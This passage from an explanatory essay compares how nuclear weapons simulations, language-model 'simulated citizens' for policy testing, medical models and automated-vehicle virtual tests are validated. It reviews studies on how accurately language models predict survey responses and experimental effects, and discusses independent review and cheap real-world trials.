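What a ratio of 2 means depends on how the laboratory defines *U*. If *U* is one standard deviation of a bell curve, the first stage has a 2.3% chance of falling short. If *U* is two standard deviations, the chance is about 0.003%. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that the laboratories differed in how they calculated and combined uncertainties. In 2009 the National Research Council found the framework sound but wanted the laboratories to develop and document it further.

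The calculation also covers only the failures that someone has thought of. During a pause in testing from 1958 to 1961, engineers changed the explosive in the W52 warhead. When the warhead was tested in 1963, it produced only a small fraction of the expected energy. Supporters of testing cited cases like this as evidence that calculations were not enough. The Livermore physicist Ray Kidder replied that such problems mostly affected weapons that had not been tested properly before they entered service. His argument is a good reason to trust the models for weapons close to a well-tested design, but also to trust them less as replacement parts take a weapon further from that design.

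Models can fail when they predict further from past data, as they did at Livermore's National Ignition Facility, which fires lasers at a tiny capsule to make its fuel fuse. Simulations had suggested that the fuel would ignite during a campaign that ended in 2012, but the capsules released much less energy than predicted, and the fuel did not ignite until December 2022. A fuel capsule is very different from a warhead, and the modellers had no earlier successful shots to learn from, so the failure is better evidence about new designs than about old weapons that have changed little.

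The laboratories review one another's work, and their directors report each year on whether the country needs to resume testing. Outside scientists with security clearance also review some questions. But secrecy prevents most experts from checking the data, and no separate regulator licenses the weapons as the FDA licenses drugs.

### Policies tested on simulated people

A government could ask a language model to simulate how thousands of different citizens would react to a new policy, and have answers within hours. Early results looked promising. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The model reproduced their answers to a national survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook it two weeks later.

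Predicting survey answers is different from predicting the effect of a policy. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict effects, using 70 US survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and the accuracy held up for experiments that were unpublished when the model's training data ended. But predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their sizes wrong. If a model always predicts twice the real effect, the correlation is 1, but a government that relies on it will expect twice the benefit it gets.

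#### Effects that people don't show

Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou (2025) used three language models to repeat 156 experiments from psychology and management. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects that researchers had found in people. But where the original researchers had found no significant effect, the models produced one 68–83% of the time.

The simulation was therefore about equally likely to produce a significant effect whether or not people had shown one, so a significant effect in simulation is weak evidence of how people would react. Some of the original experiments may have been too small to detect a real effect, which would make the models look worse than they are. Simulated people also tend to vary too little, which can make a trivial difference between two groups look significant.

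#### New questions

Familiar questions are an easy test because a model may have been trained on the published answers. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies that included material absent from the models' training data. They used each participant's answers to hundreds of earlier questions to build a digital twin, then asked the person and the twin the same new questions.

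The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but simulated people based only on demographic details were just as accurate. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged only about 0.2. Accuracy can be high even when the correlation is low. If 75% of people support a policy, a model that always answers "support" is right 75% of the time but never identifies an opponent. Adding detailed personal data improved the correlation, so the twins did capture something about individuals. They did worse on political questions than on social ones and were less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education, which are serious weaknesses for a government planning to change welfare benefits.

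SimBench, a 2025 benchmark by Tiancheng Hu and colleagues, tested models on 20 datasets about human behaviour. The best model scored 40.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than treating every answer as equally likely and 100 is a perfect match with the spread of people's answers. The researchers also found that training models to follow instructions improved their predictions where most people agreed but worsened them where opinion was divided, as it often is about policy.

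Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies and may do considerably better. A government would need to test the model it planned to use, ideally on experiments that are still running. It could also adapt Koyun's interventional skill score to check whether the model uses the information about the policy.

Even good predictions of survey experiments would still leave much unknown about how well simulation can predict the effects of a policy. Most of these experiments measure what people say minutes after reading a short text. A change in welfare benefits affects what people do over several years, and their employers, landlords and neighbours also react to it.

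### What carries over from medicine

Stating the question and the context of use helps in all three fields. For example, a model of public opinion that can help choose a letter's wording may fail to predict who will pay. Requiring stronger evidence for riskier decisions also works outside medicine. A tax office can reasonably use simulated people to narrow 50 draft letters to five, then send those to real taxpayers, but the same simulation would be far too weak to justify cutting a benefit.

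The standards of checking the code and carrying uncertainty through to the decision also apply outside medicine. A language model has no physical equations to verify, but researchers can instead test whether its answers change when they reword a question or reorder the options.

#### A reviewer who can refuse

Risk ratings have less effect when the organisation that wants to use a model also decides whether it is good enough. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) raises this problem with five methods for assessing simulations, which rely on what companies report about themselves and offer few ways to check it. This is a particular problem when a carmaker buys models from outside suppliers. The methods also assess models one at a time, although a car's simulator joins many together.

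Under the binding UN rules, an approval authority can refuse to approve a car. The United States, by contrast, had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. An authority that can refuse approval still needs independent evidence. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026), the European Commission suggests that the authority's own confirmatory tests could be virtual. If the authority ran those tests in the manufacturer's simulation toolchain, the tests could catch a mistake in the car's software but would repeat any error in the simulator.

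Regulators are also considering virtual tests instead of physical ones in other vehicle rules. A UN workshop summarised by GlobalAutoRegs left open questions such as what qualifications the authorities need, how to define credibility levels and how large the safety margins should be.

In public policy, a government could create some of this independence by asking a statistics office or an outside panel to approve the validation plan. But the government could usually ignore their advice, whereas a drug company can't sell a new drug that the FDA has refused.

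#### A stock of past trials

Medicine has thousands of randomised trials with recorded results, and many test related drugs or different doses of the same one. The makers of nivolumab and pembrolizumab could therefore check their predictions at drug levels above and below those the new schedule would produce. The nuclear laboratories also have a large archive of tests, but they can't run another full test when a new question arises. Policy researchers have many experiments, but few that follow a major reform for years.

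Carmakers can keep collecting data, but their product changes more often than a drug does. A new camera or a software update can mean that an earlier comparison between simulation and reality no longer applies. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues recommend working out which claims each change affects, then repeating only the physical tests that support those claims.

Unlike nuclear engineers, policymakers can often run a small trial. A government would need to send each version of a letter to about 1,560 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in on-time tax payments from 50% to 55%. It would have the results within weeks of the deadline. The government could use simulated people to get ideas for what the letter should say, but it has little reason to let them replace such a cheap test.
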